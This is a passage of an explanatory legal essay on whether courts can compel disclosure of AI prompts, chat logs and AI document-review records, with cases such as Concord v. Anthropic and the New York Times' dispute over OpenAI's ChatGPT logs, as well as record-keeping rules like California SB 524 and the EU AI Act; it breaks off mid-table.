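Farrish had treated the prompts as methodology, which an opponent may ask about. Oliver held that they are also part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions, so her side should disclose them with the report. This goes further than the May order, because a judge may exclude an expert's testimony if her report omits something it must contain. It also weakens one of CLF's procedural objections, that Shell had asked for the prompts by email and never served a formal request, because Shell would not need to request something the report must already include.

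### Is choosing the documents part of the opinion?

JetStream Security's *Federal Magistrate Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Discoverable Methodology* reports that CLF's central claim was that the prompts only filtered documents and did not form anyone's opinion. Oreskes had read the selected documents herself and drawn her own conclusions. CLF also argued that Farrish had applied the wrong part of Rule 26. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) explains that the group wanted him to use the narrower rule on what an expert's report must contain, which covers the facts and data the expert considered, instead of the broad relevance standard for discovery in general. CLF contended that Oreskes could not have considered documents she never saw.

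At the May hearing, Farrish asked Shell's lawyer why it mattered which documents had reached Oreskes. The lawyer replied that documents numbered between one million and two million might flatly contradict her opinion, and that she might never have had the chance to consider them. Twigger reports that Shell wanted to use this in its pending motion to exclude her testimony as unreliable and, if that failed, in front of the jury.

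Shell has the stronger argument here. The model's selection of documents helped form Oreskes's opinion, even if AI wrote none of it. She read every document the model picked, so she could discard the irrelevant ones, but she could not notice the ones it had left out. Review tools do miss relevant documents, as the one in the opioid archive did. Such omissions are especially serious in a historian's account of what a company knew, because a handful of missing memos could change it.

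But Shell may not have needed the prompts. The documents came from Shell and its co-defendants, which still have them. If CLF gives the defendants a full list of what Oreskes read, they can search the other documents for contrary material and ask her about it in court.

This also weakens the comparison with older disputes over search software. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) treats AI prompts as the next version of the search terms and software protocols that courts have opened to discovery since Da Silva Moore (2012). In that case a company was using software to search its own files, so its opponents could not look at what the software had rejected. Shell can look at the rejected material, so the prompts are mainly evidence of whether somebody worded the search to avoid awkward documents. That is a legitimate question, but a narrower one than Shell's lawyer suggested.

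Mayer Brown calls the precedent for the May order thin, and CLF pointed out that the one case Farrish cited on methodology concerned ordinary factual discovery, not experts. Mayer Brown also worries that the order's reasoning could extend to every AI-assisted step in an expert's work, including abandoned lines of research.

The comparison with human assistants also gives CLF some support. If Kaurov had sorted the documents himself and emailed Oreskes about them, the parties' agreement might well have covered the emails. The software arguably got less protection than a person would have, although, according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026), Shell told the court that AI should not get "any special, unwritten discovery rules".

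The difference may still be justified. Shell's lawyers could ask Kaurov under oath what he was looking for and why he set a document aside, but they can't question GPT-4o that way. The model's instructions are the nearest substitute, and they may be more reliable than an assistant's memory of how he made thousands of small decisions.

CLF's complaint about timing was stronger than its complaint about fairness to AI. It said Shell had waited 88 days after receiving the report before asking, although the case schedule allowed 30 days for such motions. It also said Shell was now using the missing prompts both to demand disclosure and to argue for excluding Oreskes. Oliver was not persuaded. CLF may have hurt its case by not objecting, in its signed responses of September 2025, that Shell's requests came by email.

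The order may produce nothing. CLF says no log exists in any form. If that's true, it can comply only by saying so formally after a proper search. Minerva26 argues that such a search has to include asking Microsoft, whose service may keep prompts for a time to monitor abuse. If Microsoft has nothing either, the dispute moves on to whether CLF had a duty to keep the prompts. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* lists exclusion of the expert and adverse instructions to the jury among the possible penalties.

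Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and it doesn't cover everything an expert's side does with AI. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that the May order did not rule on lawyers' prompts, privilege or work product, or on whether to admit Oreskes's testimony. Lawyers can also agree to different terms. Minerva26 advises those who want to protect AI prompts and outputs to name them in the agreement, since words like "notes" are no longer enough.

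An expert may also benefit from volunteering her prompts. Arnold & Porter think a disciplined set of prompts could make her work more credible. If Oreskes's report had included the full instruction, a sample of rejected documents and an explanation of how Kaurov tested the search, Shell would have had much less to dispute.

### Concord v. Anthropic

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023, claiming that it had copied their song lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduced them for users. The publishers' side collected evidence for the second claim by prompting Claude and recording its answers. Anthropic wanted to know how much effort that had taken.

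The court in California widened the disclosure in stages. In May 2025, Anthropic got only selected prompts. Arnold & Porter (2026) report that the court, following Tremblay, protected the investigative prompts that the publishers' lawyers had written and Claude's answers to them. In the autumn, the disclosure grew to include counts of successful and failed attempts. In December, the court ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts that their investigators and client witnesses had used since the lawsuit began, but the attorneys' own prompts stayed private.

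Protection depended on who had used a prompt, even if a lawyer had written it. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, explains that lawyers' prompts stayed protected if no testifying witness had used them, but that testimony by investigators or client witnesses who had run the prompts for the lawyers waived the protection. The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Nobles*, where the defence lost protection for part of its investigator's report because it had called him to testify about the same interviews.

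Cox regards the result as ordinary trial practice. If a witness is going to say that the prompts were simple, or that anyone could have got the same lyrics, the other side should be able to find out how many tries it took and what the unsuccessful prompts were. A publisher that tested Claude privately and never used the tests in court would be in a much better position to refuse to disclose them.

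### Why the failures matter

Suppose a prompt has a 1 per cent chance on each try of getting Claude to print a song's lyrics, and the tries are independent. The chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. An investigator who runs the prompt 300 times therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one success to show the court.

The same calculation for other prompts shows why a single success tells a court so little about how often the prompt works:

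| How often the prompt works | Chance of at least one success in 300 tries | Average number of successes in 300 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.9% | 30 |
| 1 in 2 | Over 99.9% | 150 |

An investigator who tries a prompt 300 times will almost certainly have a success to show if the prompt works half the time or one time in ten, and will probably have one even if it works one time in a hundred. A judge who sees only that success can't tell these cases apart, but could easily do so given the number of successes and tries. If the investigator reports three successes in 300 tries, the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 3 per cent.

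One success is enough to answer some questions. If Anthropic denied that Claude could reproduce a certain song at all, a single genuine copy would prove it wrong, even if 299 other attempts failed. The failures matter when the publishers make a claim about ordinary use, such as how often a customer who asks for lyrics will get them.

Counts can also mislead because investigators change their prompts as they learn. Three successes in 300 tries might come from one prompt run 300 times, or from a hundred prompts run three times each, of which one worked every time and the rest never did. In the second case, Claude reliably reproduces the lyrics for anyone who knows the working prompt. The content of the prompts also matters, because a request for "a song about rain" is much better evidence about ordinary users than a prompt that quotes half the song and asks Claude to continue. Anthropic therefore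 had reason to want the prompts even after it had the counts.

Under the December order, a lawyer could privately try 300 prompts, find one that works, and give only that one to an investigator, who would then truthfully testify that it succeeded ten times out of ten. The lawyer's 299 failures would remain protected. Anthropic could partly address this by running the disclosed prompt on the same version of Claude to measure how often it works, and by asking the investigator where the prompt came from. Neither step would reveal how many prompts the lawyer had discarded.

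A similar question arises because Kaurov did not save his experimental prompts. Trying several wordings and judging them by how well they found documents that Oreskes already knew to be relevant would have been careful research. But if he kept the wording whose results were worst for Shell, the selection of documents was biased before she read any of them. There is no public evidence that he did this, but without the discarded prompts CLF will find it harder to prove that he didn't.

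## How do litigants check material they are not allowed to read?

Litigants who are not allowed to read a record can still study a description of it, test a random sample, or have someone else read it. The usual methods, from least to most revealing, are a privilege log, a sample, private inspection by a judge, inspection by a court-appointed specialist called a special master, and disclosure only to the other side's outside lawyers.

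### Privilege logs

Federal Rule 26(b)(5)(A) requires a party that withholds a document as privileged or as work product to say so and to describe the document in a way that "will enable other parties to assess the claim", without revealing the protected content. The rules do not require a privilege log, as Reed Smith's *It Has Been a Privilege* points out, but Arnold & Porter's *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here* (2025) describes logs as still the main way to comply.

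Bradley Heppner's lawyers used a privilege log for the documents he had made with Claude. The log described the documents as an AI-generated analysis that gave facts to counsel "for [the] purpose of obtaining legal advice", according to *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Assertion for AI-Generated Research* (Del Pizzo and Singh, 2026). The table compares the wording of that description with the fields a log usually has.

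| Usual field | What the other side can check with it | What the description of Heppner's documents says |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Whether the document came before the legal trouble | Nothing |
| Author | Whether a client, a lawyer or an outsider wrote it | AI generated it, but not who wrote the prompts |
| Recipients | Whether it stayed confidential | It was for counsel, with no mention of the AI provider |
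| Type | Whether courts usually protect such documents | An "analysis" |
| Subject and purpose | Whether it concerned legal advice or a lawsuit | Giving counsel facts in order to get legal advice |
| Protection claimed | Which legal test applies | Implies privilege, with no mention of preparing for litigation |

The description is strongest on the documents' purpose. It leaves out whether a lawyer had asked for them and what the AI provider could do with the text, both of which counted against Heppner.

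A better entry might have read "Reports the client generated with the consumer version of Claude, on his own initiative, and later sent to counsel." This would have made the weakness of the claim obvious without revealing anything about his defence. The people who write logs have little reason to volunteer such details. Heppner's lawyers did at least say that AI had generated the documents, which made the claim easier for prosecutors to challenge than if the entry had read "Client's notes for counsel."

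Long chats are also awkward to log. A single entry for a chat of 200 prompts can hide pages that don't qualify for protection (some of Kris Tate's did not), while 200 separate entries would be expensive to write. Parties can agree to describe documents by category instead, and since 1 December 2025 they have had to discuss such choices early. The US Supreme Court (2025) amended Rule 26(f) so that the parties' discovery plan must cover "the timing and method" of describing what they withhold, and Rule 16(b) so that a judge can put the arrangement in the scheduling order. Neither amendment lists what a log must contain.

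### Sampling the discarded documents

A privilege log lists only documents that a party found and then withheld, so it omits relevant documents that a search rejected by mistake. A random sample can reveal those missed documents while keeping the prompts private, as in Redgrave's test of its AI review tool.

Lawyers use two measures of how much a search missed. Recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones.

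Suppose a search finds 1,800 relevant documents and discards 100,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discards and find 3 relevant ones, so the elusion rate is 0.2 per cent. If the sample is typical, the search missed about 200 documents. It therefore found 1,800 of about 2,000 relevant documents, a recall of about 90 per cent.

But three is a small count, and another sample might easily have contained one or six. The 95 per cent interval for 3 in 1,500 runs from about 0.04 to 0.58 per cent, or between 40 and 580 missed documents. Recall could therefore be anywhere from roughly 76 to 98 per cent. In a 2026 case against Uber, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted the company to aim for 85 per cent recall instead of 75. The sample in this example would suggest that a search had reached 75 per cent, but it would be too small to show whether the search had reached 85.

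A search can also have a low elusion rate and poor recall. In July 2026 the parties to James v. Cerebras Systems, a suit by authors over AI models allegedly trained on pirated books, agreed on detailed rules for AI document review. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the parties expect elusion of no more than 3 per cent. Kelly Twigger considers that limit demanding in her podcast episode on the agreement (Twigger, *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*), but a search that discarded 100,000 documents could meet it while missing 3,000 relevant ones. If that search found 1,800 relevant documents, its recall would be 37.5 per cent.

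The Cerebras parties must also report recall, so the other side would notice a problem, but only elusion above 3 per cent triggers the duty to discuss and correct it. Recall is the better target when relevant documents are rare, and Twigger says courts have generally accepted recall of 70 to 80 per cent.

A smaller margin of error costs more money because it requires a larger sample, and people have to read every document in it. The Cerebras agreement sets a margin of 2 percentage points, where many reviews use 5. By the standard formula, that raises the sample from about 385 documents to about 2,400.

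### What a good score can hide

The people who read the sample usually work for the party that ran the search, and they apply its definition of relevance. If that definition is wrong, they repeat the error. Suppose the other side asks a drug company for complaints about side effects and packaging, but the company's lawyers set up the software and instruct the reviewers to look only for complaints about side effects. The reviewers will count every packaging complaint in the sample as correctly discarded, so the search could score 90 per cent while missing all the packaging complaints.

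The test also covers only documents that reached the software. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust case, LinkedIn first used 25 search strings to reduce its files to 204,444 documents and then ran an AI tool on those. If strings like these kept 80 per cent of the relevant documents and the tool found 90 per cent of those, overall recall would be 72 per cent, but a test of only the tool's discards would still show 90 per cent. The Cerebras agreement deals with this by requiring a separate test of the documents that the search terms rejected.

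Recall gives every document the same weight, although one missing memo may matter more than 199 routine emails. At an industry conference in 2026, a mock judge approved generative AI review based on its validation statistics. Cameron (2026), in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, called reliance on those familiar numbers "precisely the problem". The statistics can still help identify a search that missed too much, but they are weak evidence that it looked for the right things.

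### Should the other side see how the software learned?

An opponent who distrusts the lawyers' definition of relevance will want to know what they told the software. In the older kind of technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers marked a first batch of documents, called the seed set, as relevant or not, and the software learned from their marks. Generative AI tools follow written prompts instead.

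Judges have disagreed for over a decade about whether parties must share seed sets, the documents used to train review software. When Judge Andrew Peck approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in Da Silva Moore in 2012, he stressed transparency, but in 2015 he described the decisions as split in cases where the parties had not agreed to share their seed sets. The Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose principles American judges often cite, has long advised that the party producing documents is best placed to choose its own methods. That supports a company's choice of software, but the company may still have to show that the software worked.

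In the summer of 2026, two judges in the same California district reached different results within days of each other. In Schulte, LinkedIn's AI tool made the final relevance decisions, and people checked samples. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls Schulte the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. The plaintiffs never challenged that use, but they asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers.

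Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied a request for discovery into the defendant's use of Relativity aiR. She called it "discovery on discovery", which courts disfavour unless the requesting party can show a specific deficiency in what it received. The size of the document set was not enough, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026).

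The plaintiffs cannot measure elusion themselves because only LinkedIn has the data. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* suggests that they can still look for gaps by comparing the production with other sources or noting missing email threads. This may expose a large gap, but it is unlikely to expose a few hundred scattered omissions. LinkedIn's lawyers must also sign a certification that they made a reasonable inquiry, which gives them a reason to test the search even if nobody else sees the results.

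Two days after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson made Uber give the FTC 300 randomly chosen documents from its seed set that Uber's reviewers had marked as not relevant. The reviewers were marking only about 10 per cent of documents as relevant. Uber attributed this to its broad search terms, but the FTC suspected that Uber was defining relevance too narrowly. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) quotes Hixson as saying there was "no real way to answer that question without data".

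Uber argued that the documents were work product because the marks would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that the relevant documents would then be work product too, and no party would ever have to produce anything. He also noted that the court in Winfield v. City of New York (2017), the case Uber cited, had ordered a sample of 300.

*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) links the different outcomes to LinkedIn's agreement with the plaintiffs, which required the company only to disclose that it was using TAR. The agreement probably mattered, but the judges also seem to disagree about whether a court needs evidence of a fault before it orders disclosure. Beeler wanted that evidence first, while Hixson ordered disclosure to find out whether there was a fault.

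Hixson's approach is better when the sample is small. Uber said it could deliver the documents in about a week, and the FTC could then judge their relevance itself, which it could not have done if Uber had run an elusion test. The drawback is that the FTC receives irrelevant documents it had no other claim to, and some may concern people outside the case.

### Prompts as the new seed sets

In a paper posted in July 2026, Tara Emory and Maura Grossman argue that courts should ordinarily protect the prompts lawyers write for document review. Emory sits on the steering committee of the Sedona Conference's AI working group, and Grossman co-wrote the reanalysis of Redgrave's review tool. ComplexDiscovery's *Prompt privacy* describes their main example, an imaginary fraud case against a healthcare staffing company.

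The company's lawyers first give the AI tool a prompt that repeats the plaintiff's request, and it misses relevant documents. They add the name of an employee, Marcus Chen, because witnesses said he challenged management, and then their theory that pressure to raise margins without cutting revenue can be a sign of billing fraud. Finally, they tell the tool to ignore letters about an unrelated supplier's money troubles. The prompt now contains facts from interviews, a legal theory and a third party's secrets. A list of search terms would reveal much less, so Emory and Grossman think courts should treat prompts and search terms differently.

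Mack and Robinson (2026), in *EDRM Project and Advisory Council Leaders Author Groundbreaking Paper*, report that final prompts would get strong protection and drafts even stronger protection, because drafts show how the lawyer's thinking changed. A prompt that just copies the other side's request would get little or none. A serious deficiency in the production could justify a limited look at the prompts.

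Emory and Grossman also predict that lawyers who expect to disclose their prompts will write vaguer ones, which would make searches worse for both sides. This is plausible, since their own example improved as the prompt became more specific. But their test of the prompts on a real review tool does not show how lawyers would behave if courts required disclosure.

The instruction to ignore the supplier is the part of the example that most challenges their position. The plaintiff might not agree that the supplier is unrelated, and an exclusion is an obvious place for a mistaken or dishonest definition of relevance. A sample of the discarded documents may not expose the error or dishonesty. If the instruction removed 200 documents out of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 45 per cent chance of containing any of them.

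The Cerebras parties instead agreed to disclose every prompt and to send each change within three business days, marked up against the earlier version. Twigger said she would never agree to this herself. Her best explanation is that Cerebras's lawyers also represent OpenAI in its copyright cases and had learned there how expensive it is to fight over each AI question separately.

AI review tools also produce a record that seed sets lacked. The tool LinkedIn used writes a reason for each decision, then a counterargument listing assumptions or facts that might change the answer. Berman and colleagues say it is still unclear whether courts will order parties to disclose this text. It could show an opponent where the definition of relevance went wrong, but it might also repeat much of the prompt.

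### Having a judge or special master look

In camera review can settle questions that a log cannot, because the judge reads the document itself. Judges Patti and Dorfman both used it in the disputes over Warner's and Tate's requests and chats. It works best for a small number of documents. The opposing lawyers may know why an innocent-looking phrase matters, but they can't point it out to the judge because they can't see the document.

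A special master has more time and often more technical knowledge. Grossman is a special master in the hair relaxer litigation in Illinois, where she helped negotiate an AI review protocol with one defendant, RNA Corporation, in April 2026. RNA has to produce the relevant documents from its seed set and describe the irrelevant ones by category. Reviewers then read a sample of at least 2,500 documents without knowing how the AI tool classified them, and the parties presume that 80 per cent recall is good enough.

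RNA keeps its final prompts. Emory and Grossman, who present the protocol as a model, would let a judge or special master inspect such prompts if the results were poor or suggested deliberate bias. This seems a sensible compromise, though Grossman helped design the arrangement she recommends. However, a narrow definition of relevance can produce results that look good, so the conditions for inspection might never be met. The category descriptions help because a plaintiff who sees "complaints about packaging" listed as irrelevant can object.

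### Outside lawyers only, and orders against waiver

If the opponent's lawyers need to see the material, a court can let them read it and forbid them to share it with their client. The Cerebras agreement does this for prompts that a party considers proprietary. The party may withhold such a prompt from general disclosure, but has to log it and let the other side's lawyers inspect it. Those lawyers can then argue about the prompt's contents, which they couldn't do from a log alone, but they can't ask their client's engineers what it means unless the court allows it.

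Showing protected material to an opponent normally risks waiver. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d), a court can order that disclosure in its case doesn't waive privilege or work-product protection there or in any other federal or state proceeding. Without such an order, a party that discloses something by accident may have to prove that it took reasonable care. The Cerebras agreement includes such an order, and ComplexDiscovery advises lawyers to get one before they share prompts voluntarily. Otherwise, sharing a single prompt could expose others on the same subject to disclosure.

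Alongside an order against waiver, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) imposes a duty to undo mistakes. A party told that it has received privileged material by accident must return, isolate or destroy it, and take reasonable steps to retrieve any copies it passed on. Retrieving copies is simple enough if they are in a colleague's inbox, but much harder if somebody has pasted the document into an AI tool.

### Jeffries v. Harcros

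That problem was central to Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals, in which residents near a chemical plant in Kansas City allege that its emissions made them ill. The court had already limited documents marked confidential to secure AI tools. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell extended the restriction to everything the parties produced in discovery, so nobody may put any of it into an "open" tool, one that trains on what users submit.

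*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) gives two reasons for the ban. Once a model has trained on a document, it is practically impossible to retrieve or delete the information, and two of the defendants were also subject to European data protection law. The parties must give written notice before they use an AI tool on discovery material (Mealey's, *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools*, 2026).

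The plaintiffs objected that the order would raise their costs and limit their right to publish documents that weren't confidential. Mitchell answered that they could still publish those documents, and could use AI as long as the tool was closed. The limit on AI tools seems to make more sense for privileged documents disclosed by accident, which nobody will have marked as needing care, than for documents a party can post on a website.

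Training a model on a document doesn't mean other users can retrieve it, and a model is less likely to reproduce one company's email than a famous song lyric. But the provider may keep an ordinary copy of whatever a user submits, and a recipient has limited means of checking what happens to it. For example, Alan Tillman was the trademark defendant whose coding agent could open Airbnb's files. Before he submitted anything, his protective order required him to certify in writing that he could delete all confidential information from the AI tool.

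Robinson reports that Tillman said he could erase his own folder but "cannot independently certify the operation of provider-controlled retention or backup systems". The judge barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material. A law firm with a business account could rely on its contract, but it usually can't inspect the provider's backups either.

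## Which records of AI use must be kept?

Most people who use AI at work have no general legal duty to keep a record of it. The main exceptions are people who expect a lawsuit, police officers in California and, from December 2027, organisations that make or use certain high-risk AI systems in the European Union.

Everyone else has to decide how much to keep. If they keep nothing, nobody can later check how they did the work, which is CLF's problem with its missing prompts. But other people may read any records they do keep. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. In one case, a teenager was suing Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm to his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a chat in which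 he asked what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer says the messages did not affect the outcome.

Stored chats can also reach strangers without a court order. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. Anyone who breaks into a programmer's computer can also read the plain-text transcripts that Claude Code stores there.

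### Litigation holds

In the United States, a party has to preserve evidence once it knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter in a lawsuit. This duty can begin before anyone sues. A federal court in New York wrote in Zubulake v. UBS Warburg (2003) that the party must then suspend routine deletion and start a "litigation hold". If the patient had threatened legal action, the drug company's lawyer would have had to keep her chat about the complaint even if it was privileged, although she might never have had to show it to anyone.

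A legal hold has to cover AI tools quickly, because a provider may erase a deleted chat within 30 days. A company that tells its staff to save emails but not chatbot conversations could lose those conversations before the other side knows they exist.

Federal Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a party loses because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the loss harms the other side, a judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Intent is hard to prove, especially when the lost records were the best evidence of what the party was hiding.

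### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act requires some records whether or not anyone expects a dispute. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. The system's provider (Article 19) and the organisation using it (Article 26(6)) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help judges research the law, but a company lawyer's chatbot would not normally count.

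None of these duties applies yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, and says lawmakers wanted technical standards to be ready first. The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

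Even when the rules apply, an auditor may not learn much from the logs. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A recruitment log might record that the software gave an applicant 43 out of 100 at 2.02 pm, but not the text the software read. An auditor could then count the applicants the software rejected but might not be able to work out why. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone if an applicant first suspected discrimination in month eight.

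### Draft One

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, uses a variant of ChatGPT to draft police reports from body camera audio. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it, and can paste it into their department's records system. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the officer had written.

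Axon designed Draft One this way deliberately. One of its product managers said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, or to leave extra copies "floating around". Another employee argued that nobody makes an officer save every draft she types in a word processor. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) adds that not saving work to the cloud prevents reports from being stored outside the department's records system.

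EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processor draft, has two authors. If the final report contains a false statement, an officer could blame the software, and nobody could check without the AI's draft. EFF has the better argument. The AI's draft is the best evidence of whether the officer corrected its mistakes. Disclosing it may be a "disclosure headache" for a prosecutor, but it may also be a defendant's only chance to find a mistake. Axon's concern about stray copies is reasonable, but a department could address it by keeping the draft in its own system.

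In October 2025 the governor signed *California SB 524*, which requires police officers to disclose in their reports when they used AI to write them. Departments must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and any footage it drew on. In a California State Senate press release, a public defender warns that police narratives too often become "the default truth". The law also protects officers, since the AI's draft does not count as an officer's statement. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the final report but will struggle to present the software's errors as the officer's earlier account.

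EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply unless Axon changed it. Axon then announced an option to keep original drafts, planned for December 2025 and off by default. Departments can also have drafts deleted along with the footage. In its guide, Axon warns them not to choose this setting if they have to keep reports longer than the footage.

Even with the new option, Axon does not store the extra details that officers can type or dictate before the software writes anything. It records only that an officer gave some. The guide tells officers to think of these details as "an informal memo for your eyes only". Suppose the first draft says that a suspect reached for his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. The AI may have invented it, or the officer may have entered it. An auditor couldn't tell which from the saved draft alone and would need the officer's notes as well.

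### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times and other publishers want ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it gives users text copied from their articles. The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and reminded it the next month to preserve ChatGPT's output. OpenAI kept deleting chats that users had erased or marked as temporary. When the publishers asked for a court order in January 2025, OpenAI said it had no way to preserve only the chats that mentioned their work.

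On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI's answer in January may help explain why the order was so broad. According to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025), the company called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation because it overrode users' decisions to delete data. The order stopped applying to new chats that September.

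By then the two sides were arguing about how many chats the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI chose the 20 million at random from chats dated December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business customers. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and in November she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

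OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. She had relied partly on Concord, but OpenAI (2025) argued that the judge in that case never had to decide whether to order wholesale production, because Anthropic had volunteered 5 million prompt-output pairs. The publishers called the privacy concern "a pretext". While Wang was still considering the request, OpenAI also filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein. Wang refused to change her mind, and in December OpenAI told Stein in an updated brief that disclosure on this scale was far out of proportion to the needs of the case.

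Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. A district judge overturns this kind of ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he said Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

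The judges had good reason to reject OpenAI's search, because it would have let the company decide which chats counted as evidence against it. But a neutral expert could have run the search and exposed far fewer conversations to the publishers' lawyers. Stein's point that users volunteered their chats also doesn't apply to people like the patient, who never typed anything into ChatGPT.

OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per chat. In January, Wang told the company that it had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable". A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. In March, she ordered it to produce another 88 million logs from before it had a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. She put off deciding whether to penalise the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins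 Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The publishers asked again for sanctions against OpenAI on 9 July 2026. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI had already collected 78 million de-identified chats by June 2023 and had tools for searching them. Yet in May 2025 an OpenAI witness had sworn that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The publishers want the court to find that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work, and to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats in its defence.

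They also say that more than a million chats chosen for the sample were deleted before OpenAI delivered it, and that a processing error affected another 731,402. OpenAI replaced them all, so at least 8.7 per cent of the sample consists of substitutes.

A gap like this can matter if copied text is rare. Suppose it appears in one in 1,000 of the surviving chats but is ten times as common among a missing 5 per cent. The true rate would then be 1.45 in 1,000, which is 45 per cent higher than in the surviving chats. If the missing chats were much like the others, restoring them would barely change the rate. Nobody can now check which is true, because OpenAI has told the publishers that it can't recover the deleted chats.

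OpenAI disputes the publishers' account, saying they are trying to "rewrite history" and want an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It had already said in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million chats since April 2025. The publishers answer that OpenAI must have buried the chats among its training data. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the public version of the publishers' motion blacks out much of the key testimony. In early November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle much of the copyright case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

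### What removing names protects

De-identification removes names, email addresses, phone numbers and other details that directly identify a person. A lawyer who opens a random chat then can't immediately tell who wrote it, and can't look up a neighbour by name. But a patient's complaint could still identify her if it mentions a rare side effect, a small hospital and the week she was admitted.

Search logs can identify people even without their names. In 2006 AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 users, replacing each name with a number. The numbers let anyone group all of one person's searches. Two New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to a widow in Georgia, partly because she had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

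The ChatGPT sample is safer in this respect because OpenAI chose random conversations instead of collecting everything from particular users. But one long conversation can contain as many clues as months of searches. The prompt-output pairs in Concord would usually reveal less, since each contains a single question and answer. AOL put its data on the open internet, while the ChatGPT logs went to lawyers and experts under a protective order. Those limits on access probably protect someone with a recognisable story more than removing her name does.

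Removing more text can also defeat the purpose of disclosure. The publishers complained that OpenAI's redactions had removed their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches. If nothing links one user's chats, an auditor can't tell whether a hundred people each got one copied article or one person got a hundred.

### What an auditor could still check

Organisations can also limit the risk by choosing how long to keep records and who can open them. The table compares five policies. A hashed log, a simple form of cryptographic commitment, stores a short fingerprint of each record instead of its text.

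| Policy | What an auditor could check a year later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retention | Every prompt, answer and failed attempt | A thief or an opponent could get all of it |
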